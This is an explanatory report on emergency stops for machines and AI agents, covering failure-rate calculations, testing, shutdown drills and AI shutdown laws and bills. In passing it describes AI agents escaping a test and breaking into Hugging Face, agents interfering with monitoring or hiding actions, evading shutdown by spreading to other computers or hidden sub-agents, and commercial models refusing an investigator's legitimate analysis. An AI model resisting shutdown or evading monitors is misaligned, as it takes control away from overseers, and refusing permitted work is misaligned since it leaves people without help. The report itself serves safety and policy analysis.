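The signal would also give attackers a new target. Cryptography can stop them from forging permission to run, but they can cause damage just by blocking the real messages. HotHardware warns that a chip kill switch could attract hackers. *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* (Castro, 2024) argues that building these controls into chips would raise costs and make American chipmakers less competitive, and that users in the US and abroad would worry about the US government shutting down their computers.

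These objections are weaker if each data centre operator sends its own signal, because one outage or attack would then affect only one operator. But that version would not work if an operator refused to send the signal, which is one of the main reasons for involving the authorities. Neither version would cover the chips already in use, unless their makers could add the function later. A chip-level stop would also end everything else running on the same chip, so it would need to work on small groups of chips to avoid stopping thousands of harmless programs.

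### Models that other people have downloaded

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop answering requests. It loses this control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then copy the weights and run the model on their own hardware without contacting the developer.

When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack data because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own servers. No outside provider could block its requests there, and an attacker running the same model on their own servers would be just as hard to block.

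The developer can remove the files from its website, ask hosting services to do the same and tell users to delete their copies, but it can't check that they have done so. Cruise could correct its robotaxis with a software update because it still controlled them, but a developer has no such control over a downloaded model. A keep-alive check wouldn't solve the problem, because it would have to be in the software that runs the weights, which the user can edit or replace.

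The copies are also hard to find. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the data centres that could train one. They add that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move to other computers faster than anyone can detect it and order a shutdown.

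Keeping a model's weights private helps its developer stop an agent only while the developer also controls where the model runs. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that licenses a private model from its developer, adapts it and runs it in a rented data centre. The licence restricts what the company may build and sell, but gives the developer no technical means of stopping the resulting agent. The data centre operator could still disconnect the agent, and a bank could reject its passwords. A developer that wants its own way to stop the agent has to arrange it before handing over the weights.

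## How the reliability of a stop is calculated and tested

An emergency stop for a machine or AI agent can fail without the company noticing. A safety contactor that stays closed during normal work can weld shut, and the motor will run as before. A technician can bridge the terminals of an emergency stop button during a repair and forget to remove the wire. The password that a stop button uses to freeze an AI agent's bank payments can expire. Each of these faults stays hidden until someone presses the button, perhaps months later.

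In February 1991, an American factory worker was reaching into an injection moulding machine when the press began to close. She pushed the emergency stop button, but the press kept moving, according to *Employee's hand punctured by malfunctioning press*, a record from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. She then tried a mechanical safety stop, which also failed, and the press closed on her hand.

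The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had a blowout preventer on the seabed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well in an emergency. The well blew out on 20 April 2010, and 11 people died. Investigators from the US Chemical Safety Board found disconnected wires and a drained battery in one of the device's two control units, and a miswired valve coil in the other. These faults had been there since before the crew lowered the device to the seabed. WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling report says* adds that staff had regularly tested the parts they needed for everyday drilling, but not the emergency systems. The board blamed buckled drill pipe for the failure to seal the well, so the electrical faults may not have changed the outcome.

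### Measuring dangerous failures

A safe failure stops a machine unnecessarily, while a dangerous failure prevents it from stopping. For a function that acts more than once a year, engineers measure dangerous failures by PFH, their average frequency per hour. For a function that acts once a year or less, they use PFD, the probability that it fails when needed.

ISO 13849-1 grades PFH in performance levels (PL) from a (least dependable) to e (most dependable). IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 3. *Machine Safety*, a university textbook chapter (Lundteigen, 2026), sets the two scales side by side. The last column below converts the hourly rates into years of continuous operation.

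| PL | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 1 | 3×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The designer chooses the required performance level (PL) by considering how bad an injury could be, how often people come near the danger and whether they could avoid it. In Lundteigen's example, a circular saw must lose power when someone opens its door, and this safety function requires PL d.

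IEC 61508 sets a range for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) at each safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 function fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands. The failure rate falls tenfold with each further level, up to SIL 4, where a function fails between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands.

Emergency stops don't fit neatly into this scheme. Many buttons go unpressed for years, which would call for PFD, but ISO 13849-1 excludes such rarely used functions. Lundteigen notes that designers often treat an emergency stop as a frequently used function anyway. This matters because PFH calculations assume that regular use will reveal most of the faults that monitoring misses, which can't happen if nobody presses the button.

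### What goes into the calculation

The calculated reliability of a stop depends on how long each part lasts, how many of its faults the system detects, whether a second part can take over, and whether one cause can disable both. The circular saw example shows how these factors combine.

When someone opens the saw's door, a contactor cuts the power. Contactors wear out with use, so their makers state a value called B10D, the number of operations by which 10 per cent of them have failed dangerously. The mean time to dangerous failure, in years, is

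MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × operations per year)

Lundteigen assumes a B10D of 2 million. If the door opens once a day, the mean time to dangerous failure is about 55,000 years. If it opens once a minute for 16 hours a day, the mean time falls to 57 years, or about 2×10⁻⁶ failures an hour. The reliability of the same part therefore depends on how often the machine uses it.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself. With coverage of 75 per cent, the saw's control system detects three out of four dangerous contactor failures and stops the saw. That leaves 5×10⁻⁷ undetected dangerous failures an hour.

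If the saw had two contactors that failed independently, and someone inspected them every year, the pair would fail about 2×10⁻⁹ times an hour, a rate over 200 times lower than for one contactor. But identical contactors in the same cabinet are exposed to the same heat, dust and voltage surges. Lundteigen assumes that 10 per cent of failures have a common cause and disable both. The pair's failure rate is then 5.2×10⁻⁸ an hour, only about ten times lower than for one contactor. Because common causes account for almost all of that rate, a third identical contactor would reduce it very little.

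ISO 13849-1 requires a design with two channels to score at least 65 out of 100 for its precautions against such shared weaknesses (IFA, 2017). The score does not measure how often a common cause will make both channels fail.

### The Siemens emergency stop

Ding and colleagues reproduce the full calculation for a conventional Siemens emergency stop, the design they compared with their humanoid's. Its parts form a chain, so the designer adds their failure rates:

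| Part | Dangerous failures per hour | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (the button) | 9.06×10⁻¹⁰ | 12% |
| Logic (safety controller, input and output modules) | 5.00×10⁻⁹ | 68% |
| Two contactors | 1.45×10⁻⁹ | 20% |
| **Total** | **About 7.35×10⁻⁹** | |

A year has 8,760 hours, so the stop fails dangerously about 6.4×10⁻⁵ times a year, or once in 15,500 years. This rate applies only to parts within their useful life, and Lundteigen suggests replacing them about every ten years, so it does not mean that any stop will last 15,500 years. Among 10,000 machines, there would be about two dangerous failures every three years.

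The total is slightly better than the PL e band in Lundteigen's table requires. On the general IEC 61508 scale, it would fall in the range for SIL 4, but IEC 62061 does not allow that level for machinery. Lundteigen thinks the likely reason is that people interact with machines too much for anyone to keep human error that rare. The Siemens stop therefore counts as PL e and SIL 3.

The three-digit figures look more precise than they are. Ding and colleagues also give results from the IEC 62061 method for the same equipment. With that method, the contactors come out at 7.30×10⁻⁹, five times the earlier figure, and the button at 1.19×10⁻¹⁰, less than a seventh of the earlier figure. The total is 1.24×10⁻⁸. Both methods lead to the same performance level, and the data can't support much more precision than that. In 2026, ISO published a technical report on calculating PFH with Markov models,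 which follow a system as it moves between working and failed states. These models describe repairs and partial failures better, but their results still depend on the failure rates engineers enter.

The calculation also ends at the contactors, so it does not cover a worn spindle brake. According to Lundteigen's *Reliability Analysis*, manufacturers' failure rates generally exclude mistakes in installation and use, although such mistakes probably cause more failures in practice than random faults do. For example, a wire left across the button's terminals would prevent the stop from working without changing any number in the table.

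### How often to test

Regular tests limit how long a hidden fault can last. Suppose a stop has a single channel, nobody uses it between tests, and undetected dangerous failures occur at a rate of λ per hour. Just after a successful test, the chance that the stop has failed is zero. It then rises steadily and reaches about λT just before the next test, T hours later. The average over the interval is half of that:

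PFD ≈ λT/2

With λ at 10⁻⁶ per hour, yearly testing gives a PFD of 4.4×10⁻³, or one failure in about 230 demands. Monthly testing gives 3.7×10⁻⁴, or one in about 2,700. The formula works only while λT is below about 0.1.

Testing more often can achieve as much as adding equipment. Adding a second identical channel while keeping the yearly test would give a PFD of about 4.6×10⁻⁴, assuming that 10 per cent of failures have a common cause. That is slightly worse than the PFD of a single channel tested every month.

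These figures assume that a test finds every fault, which many tests don't. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives several reasons. A test would destroy some parts, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions. Staff can't test other parts while the plant is running, or can't do so without exposing themselves to toxic materials or high pressure.

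The next table shows what happens if tests always miss the same 10 per cent of faults, which accumulate until someone replaces the equipment after ten years.

| Test interval | Failures on demand if tests find every fault | Failures on demand if tests miss 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 in 230 | 1 in 120 |
| One month | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 210 |
| One week | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 220 |

Testing a stop more often does not make up for an incomplete test, so a company should first find out what its test misses. For example, pressing the button on a two-channel stop shows only that at least one channel works. The tester also has to check each channel separately or read the results of the automatic monitoring.

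HSE's *Control systems* calls for end-to-end tests. Its rule of thumb is that the interval between tests should be about a tenth of the expected time between demands, so a stop needed once a year should be tested roughly every five weeks. The procedure should also ensure that staff reconnect everything afterwards, since a test can leave the stop disabled.

The person who presses the button can also fail. Where safety depends on an operator's response, HSE typically assumes that the operator fails to act correctly once in ten demands, even in a well-designed system. It accepts one in 100 if exceptional care is taken over alarms, instructions and training. If the operator fails one time in ten, testing monthly instead of yearly cuts the chance that the whole stop fails from 10.4 per cent to 10.0 per cent. Better equipment makes more difference to protective stops, which often use the same contactors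 but trigger automatically.

### What a run of successful trials shows

A developer might instead test the stop by pressing the button many times and counting the failures. If the stop fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no trial fails, the 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent, which is about 3/n when n is large. After 1,000 trials without a failure, as on the Athena robot, the true failure rate could still be 0.3 per cent. A single failure in 1,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.47 per cent.

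To show a PFD below one in 1,000, the threshold for SIL 3, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Showing a PFH below 10⁻⁷ takes 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, equivalent to 1,000 machines running day and night for almost three and a half years. This is the main reason engineers work from data on individual parts, which manufacturers can test in large numbers.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a hidden fault has disabled the stop on one robot in 230. A developer who picks a robot at random and presses its button 1,000 times in an afternoon will almost always see 1,000 successes, because that robot almost certainly doesn't have the fault. Those trials provide strong evidence about that robot on that day, but little about the others or about the same robot a year later. Pressing the button once on each of 1,000 robots would be far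 more informative.

Trials must also resemble real emergencies. Suppose one emergency in 20 happens while the network is overloaded, and the overload makes the stop fail half the time. The stop will then fail in 2.5 per cent of emergencies, yet 1,000 trials on a quiet network may all succeed. HSE therefore wants the stop tested under the conditions that staff expect when it is needed. If that would be too dangerous, someone has to explain how else the faults will be found.

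Ding and colleagues planned 20 to 30 trials of their humanoid in each of eight situations, including someone breaking the light curtain while the robot was walking, picking up a cube or putting it down. So far they have reported reliability results only for the loss of the stop signal. Even 30 trials without a failure in one situation would leave an upper limit of almost 10 per cent on the failure rate.

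Random trials can't show how reliable a stop is under attack, because the attacker chooses the conditions. A hacker who finds one sequence of commands that blocks the stop can make it fail every time. The same applies to an AI agent that finds a way round its shutdown. Testers have to look for such weaknesses deliberately. If they find none, some may still exist, and how likely that is depends on how thoroughly they searched.

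Testers cannot plan a test for a state that nobody has thought of. They can come closer to covering such states by injecting faults at random, for example by killing programs, delaying messages and corrupting sensor readings, and then pressing the stop button. Lundteigen (2007) describes a "test independent failure" as one that ordinary functional tests cannot reveal, often because of a design mistake, so repeating the same test more often will not find it.

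### Why a learned controller has no accepted failure rate

Engineers can calculate a failure rate for a contactor because contactors wear out and manufacturers have seen many similar ones fail. Software does not wear out, and its failures are systematic, meaning that a fault is there from the start and makes the software fail whenever the right conditions arise. Lundteigen gives the example of a smoke detector in the wrong place, which may never detect smoke even though nothing in it has broken.

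The standards for ordinary safety software concentrate on how people specify, write, review and test it. A reviewer can compare a short stop program with its specification line by line. This doesn't work for a neural network, such as one that keeps a humanoid robot upright, because nobody can work out from its weights what the robot will do on a wet floor. A failure rate measured in one warehouse may not apply in another, and retraining produces a different controller from the one that passed the tests.

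HSE's guidance, which predates today's neural networks, calls for treating a learning system that directly controls a process as novel and assessing its risks accordingly. Ding and colleagues have no PFH for their humanoid's balancing software, so they can't add up a total PFH for its stop, as can be done for the Siemens stop.

Operating experience could eventually fill part of this gap. If 1,000 identical robots worked in similar warehouses for years with the same software, their record would be enough to estimate a failure rate. The estimate would apply only to that software version in that kind of warehouse, and few developers will want to leave their software unchanged for so long.

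### Safety cases and UL 4600

If no failure rate is available, a developer can write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is supported by evidence that someone can check.

For the AI agent that pays a company's suppliers, the main claim might be that one button ends all payments within 60 seconds. That claim depends on several narrower ones: the button works without the agent's passwords, the bank rejects the agent's requests once the company revokes its access, and nothing restarts the agent. The evidence for the last claim could be a record of tests in which staff ended the agent's process and watched every server for an hour. A reviewer might ask about servers that the company doesn't know the agent is using.

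UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, applies this approach to driverless cars and other autonomous products. It requires a safety case, lists many hazards and common mistakes that the case must address, and calls for independent assessment. It does not prescribe a failure rate or a road test. Developers must also monitor whether their claims remain true in use. For example, if a car that should stop within two seconds takes three, they have to revisit the safety case.

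This covers matters that a PFH leaves out, such as maps, training data and the behaviour of remote staff. But it does not produce a number that buyers or regulators can use to compare products, and two competent assessors may disagree about whether the same argument is good enough.

Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, objects that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

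One remedy is to have a separate team try to prove the safety case wrong, with access to the system and enough time to test it. If the team cannot do so, the safety case is better evidence than an invented failure rate, but still weaker than the calculation for a contactor, which is based on a long record of real failures.

### A shutdown drill for an AI service

A company can test much of an AI agent's stop chain by staging an emergency. For the payment agent, a drill might work like this:

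1. The organisers set a pass mark in advance, such as no more than ten fake payments and a complete stop within 30 minutes.
2. Without warning the staff on duty, they make a copy of the agent start paying fake invoices from a test account. They also start a sub-agent on a server that the staff have not been told about.
3. They record when someone notices, when that person decides to act, when the first process ends and when the last payment goes through.
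4. After the staff report that everything has stopped, the organisers check whether the hidden sub-agent is still running, whether any password still works and whether anything restarts overnight.
5. They repeat the drill at a busy time, with the usual manager absent and one of the stop's own passwords expired.

A drill that uses a copy of the agent should run it on the same bank connection and access system as the real agent, because a drill on a separate test system would not reveal an expired password on the live system. The organisers also need a second way to end the drill if the stop doesn't work.

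Software services change so often that a yearly drill is not enough. If a new server, an expired password or a software update disables the stop once a year on average, a stop tested yearly would be out of order about 37 per cent of the time. (This figure comes from the full formula, because the λT/2 shortcut is too rough for a failure rate this high.) A monthly test would cut that to about 4 per cent, and a daily one to 0.14 per cent. Nobody will run a full drill every day, but a program can check daily that the passwords still work and that the list of servers is complete. The drill can then concentrate on what the program can't check, including whether the staff notice the problem and know whom to call.

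Drills are useful mainly for finding faults that cause a failure every time, such as a missing phone number or a forgotten server. One good drill may be enough to expose such a fault. Drills won't show that the failure rate is low, because even twelve successful monthly drills leave an upper limit of about 22 per cent on that rate, the same as the humanoid's twelve trials.

Technology companies run similar tests for the opposite purpose, to check that a service keeps running. Netflix, for example, built a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off the company's own servers at random. The automatic recovery that keeps such a service running could also restart an agent that staff are trying to stop, so a company whose systems recover well from failures has particular reason to rehearse a shutdown.

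A drill also has to keep running after the first process ends, or it would miss a leftover like the one OpenAI found ten days after its first shutdowns in July 2026.

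## What laws, bills and company promises require of a stop

Companies can run such drills voluntarily, but lawmakers could also require them. Several laws, bills and policies in Europe and the United States now deal with stopping an AI system. Some create only nominal oversight, giving a person a stated power to intervene without requiring anyone to show that the person can halt the system in time. The five questions drawn from the engineering standards help identify which texts require more.

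### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has a stop clause for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or rates people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

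The law doesn't define a safe state for software. If a recruiter stops a screening tool after it has rejected 300 of 500 applicants, the 300 rejection emails may still go out. A careful provider would hold the emails until someone had checked them, but without a legal definition, a careless provider could argue that a program is safe once it has halted.

The clause sets no maximum time for a stop and doesn't require it to be independent of the system's own software. It also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. The tests must also show compliance with the oversight rules, so a provider should test its stop. But the provider chooses the thresholds, so a stop that takes an hour could pass.

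The Act is strongest on who can use the stop. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have verified it separately, although governments can exempt police and border authorities.

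Nobody has to comply with the stop clause yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2027, according to the compliance software company Modulos in *AI governance that runs on a schedule*. The Commission had proposed August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even once the rules apply, the clause probably won't cover the agent that pays a company's suppliers, because paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

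### Autonomous machines under the Machinery Regulation

Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the EU's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It keeps the directive's rule that an emergency stop must work "as quickly as possible". Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. A fault in the control system's hardware or logic must not create a hazardous situation.

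The regulation also adds rules for mobile machines that work without a driver. If such a machine needs a supervisor, the supervisor must receive enough information to follow its movements and be warned of any danger that requires intervention. The supervisor may start or stop the machine remotely or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate unless the supervisory function is active, so losing supervision stops the work, as it would with a watchdog.

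One clause allows the supervisor to act remotely only when they can see the machine and its surroundings, directly or by camera. Read literally, this would block a remote stop when the camera fails, which is when the supervisor might well want one. A sensible designer would make the machine stop by itself when the picture disappears.

For control systems that change their own behaviour through learning, the regulation requires that the machine stay within its defined task and movement space, and that people can correct it at all times. An outside body must assess safety components that rely on this kind of machine learning. Like the directive, the regulation gives no stopping time in seconds, and it applies only to machinery.

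### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill (H.R. 9917) in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Lieu's office argues in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that nothing currently requires developers of powerful models to keep a working means of intervening.

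Under the draft dated 13 July, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have 90 days to write rules for large AI developers. Each developer would need the technical ability to stop a model's inference (the computation that produces its answers), cut off its users and shut it down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take any of these steps. The duty would cover systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them.

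The bill sets no time limit for the shutdown. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights, notify users and confirm that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". That phrase applies to the shutdown only through the duty to confirm it.

DHS must then verify the shutdown by an audit, an inspection or a similar review. This would be good evidence of whether the stop worked, but it would come only after someone had needed it. The bill doesn't require a test beforehand, although DHS could add one in its rules. A technical defect also doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tested its switch could therefore leave it broken for years without penalty, as long as it met that deadline once it found the fault.

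A covered incident includes unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also includes a system hiding an action from its monitors, so DHS could sometimes act before any serious harm occurs. The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

That exclusion could matter a great deal, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test. Lieu's office cites this break-in as a reason for the bill. DHS could argue that the test was no longer structured once the agents had escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could argue the opposite, and the agents might keep running during the dispute.

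A related Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would also require a kill switch in advanced models but let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

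Senate negotiators have also drafted a broader bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The override could affect California, where officials want their own shutdown power.

### California after the 2024 veto

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, two years before the House bill. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to build in the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training, according to the text reproduced by LegiPlex. The requirement covered copies and modified versions only while the developer controlled them, so developers would not have had to shut down downloaded copies outside their control. The bill also provided for third-party audits,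 according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. The expert report that followed the veto did not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

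California did adopt SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The National Law Review's list of the law's duties does not include a shutdown capability.

Newsom changed course after the summer's incidents. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* describes his September 2026 executive order, which asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named a panel of four. One member, Jason Goldman, said the order addressed "whether a model can be reliably shut down", which matters more than whether it has a switch.

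The recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them: they would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that large developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and that the state would order a shutdown when a company refused to act.

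A demonstration before any emergency would clearly improve on the House bill, but its value would depend on who judged it. Rif Saurous, who works for the AI evaluation organisation METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relations with the laboratories. The panel therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

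### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", so no one can determine from that phrase alone whether a person had enough time to judge a target.

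Other parts of the directive are more exact. It defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon fails. No other text discussed here ties the stop directly to the time left before harm. The interface must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get an operator's input before continuing. The directive also calls for realistic testing.

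These rules are binding inside the department, but a defense secretary can rewrite them without Congress. They don't cover autonomous cyber tools, such as an AI agent that attacks computer networks. The requirement to be able to stop an engagement in time applies only to weapons designed for supervision. The directive permits other autonomous weapons but generally requires senior officials to review them instead.

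### What AI developers have promised

In May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a set level. This is a promise about whether to go ahead, though some news reports called it a kill switch. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found similar conditions for halting deployment plans in nine of the twelve company policies it compared. A company can cancel a release without being able to stop a model that is already running.

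In three published frameworks, the companies have said little about stopping a running model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal advisory group assesses dangerous capabilities and the company's leadership makes the decision. The framework gives no shutdown time. The first version, from December 2023, had called for safety drills at least once a year. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it still had to define who may pause or end an activity, so the framework had not settled this for the staff on duty.

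In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic named a Responsible Scaling Officer and promised procedures for restricting access to a deployed model in a safety emergency, along with exercises to check that staff were ready. The policy set no time limit or pass mark, and Anthropic has since rewritten it. The AI company xAI made the most direct promise in its 2025 framework, committing to shut a system down temporarily if leaving it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely. The framework makes specific people responsible for particular risks but doesn't state how quickly the shutdown must happen.

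Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found in July that the largest AI companies had weakened important safety commitments. California's SB 53 limits this a little by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But it sets no particular standards for those frameworks, so it may discourage companies from making precise commitments. For example, a company that published a ten-minute shutdown limit could break the law by missing it, while one that promised to act "promptly" would face much less risk of prosecution.

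### The texts side by side

The table leaves out SB 53, which doesn't require a stop.

| Status | Text | Known maximum time? | Works if the agent's software fails? | Ends in a safe state? | Evidence that it works? | Who can use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law, from January 2027 | EU Machinery Regulation | "As quickly as possible"; standards help to calculate it | Yes | Yes | Yes, through conformity assessment | People at the machine; a remote supervisor for some mobile machines |
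| Binding law, from December 2027 | EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | Not required | Yes, but undefined for software | General testing duty with the provider's own thresholds | Trained overseers with authority |
| Binding inside the Pentagon | Directive 3000.09, supervised weapons | Before unacceptable damage | Yes | Partly | Realistic testing | Trained operators |
| Proposal | AI Kill Switch Act | No | Not required | DHS must consider disruption to critical infrastructure | Audit after an order | The company, on its own or on DHS's order |
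| Proposal | California's recommendations, as announced | "Immediate", with no figure | Not specified | Not specified | Demonstration and outside verification | The company, or the state if it refuses |
| Vetoed proposal | California's SB 1047 | "Promptly" | Not required | Developer had to consider disruption to critical infrastructure | Third-party audit | The developer |
| Voluntary | OpenAI, 2025 | No | Not specified | Not specified | No shutdown test described | Company leadership |
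| Voluntary | Anthropic, 2025 | No | Not specified | Not specified | Exercises promised | Company staff |
| Voluntary | xAI, 2025 | No | Not specified | Not specified | No shutdown test described | Company staff |

The rules for physical machines and weapons do better on the second question than those for software. The people who wrote them could draw on decades of accidents in which control systems failed. None of the civilian AI texts requires a stop that works independently of the agent's own software, although agents have already interfered with monitoring.

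### How an oversight rule can do harm

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that a weak oversight rule isn't necessarily better than none. He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The research he reviewed suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. They struggle to tell good predictions from bad ones and often override the algorithm when it is right.

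Green argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency that would struggle to defend a system on its merits can point to the official who makes the final decision, and if the system harms someone, the blame shifts to that official. He would require agencies to show in advance, with evidence the public can examine, that using the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works.

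His evidence concerns people who judge predictions one at a time, which is harder than pressing a stop button when a robot is obviously malfunctioning. It applies better to people overseeing AI agents, because they may have to spot signs of trouble among hundreds of plausible actions.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame for a failure shifts to the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. She named the pattern after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

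The Tempe crash partly fits her account. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The blame was partly fair because she had been watching a video, but she had no control over Uber's decisions to delay emergency braking and to rely on a single, rarely checked operator.

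A stop button can make an overseer more likely to be blamed for harm they could not have prevented. If an agent makes 1,500 harmful transactions in a second, no overseer could react in time, yet an investigator will find that the overseer had a button and didn't press it. The AI Act sensibly requires overseers to have authority and training, but this also creates a named person to blame. If a provider had to publish the longest time its stop could take, it would find it harder to blame an overseer who had less time than that.

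### Leaving the numbers to standards

Supporters of general wording can reasonably reply that no legislator can choose one stopping time for both a robot arm and a credit-scoring program, and that any figure in a statute would soon be out of date. EU product law therefore states the goal and leaves the method to technical standards. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

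This has worked well for machinery. "As quickly as possible" is no more precise than the wording of the AI Act, but a designer can use ISO 13855 to turn it into a distance and ISO 13849-1 to turn it into a failure rate. The defence depends on having such standards, and the ones for machinery took decades to develop.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have been drafting prEN 18229-1, a standard for the AI Act that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. If it only repeats that a system needs a stop procedure, the gap will remain. The standard could require each provider to state the maximum number of harmful actions its system can complete before the stop takes effect, justify that number for the intended use, and test it under realistic load. It wouldn't have to set a single stopping time for every product.

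The AI Kill Switch Act also relies on standards, but companies could ignore them. DHS would have 180 days from the law's passage to publish standards for shutting down a model. The binding rules on shutdown capability would be due after only 90 days, so companies might have to build their switches before seeing the standards.

### Who may order a stop

Lawmakers have not agreed on who should be able to stop an AI system. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026), Klaassen and Frazier warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

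The American proposals differ on who decides to stop a system. Kennedy would leave the decision to the company, which knows the system best and can act soonest but loses money with every minute of downtime. The House bill would also let the federal government order a stop. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls it a drawback that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch, and a later administration might be just as tempted to use it against a company it disliked. California would give the company the first chance to act and let the state step in if the company refused.

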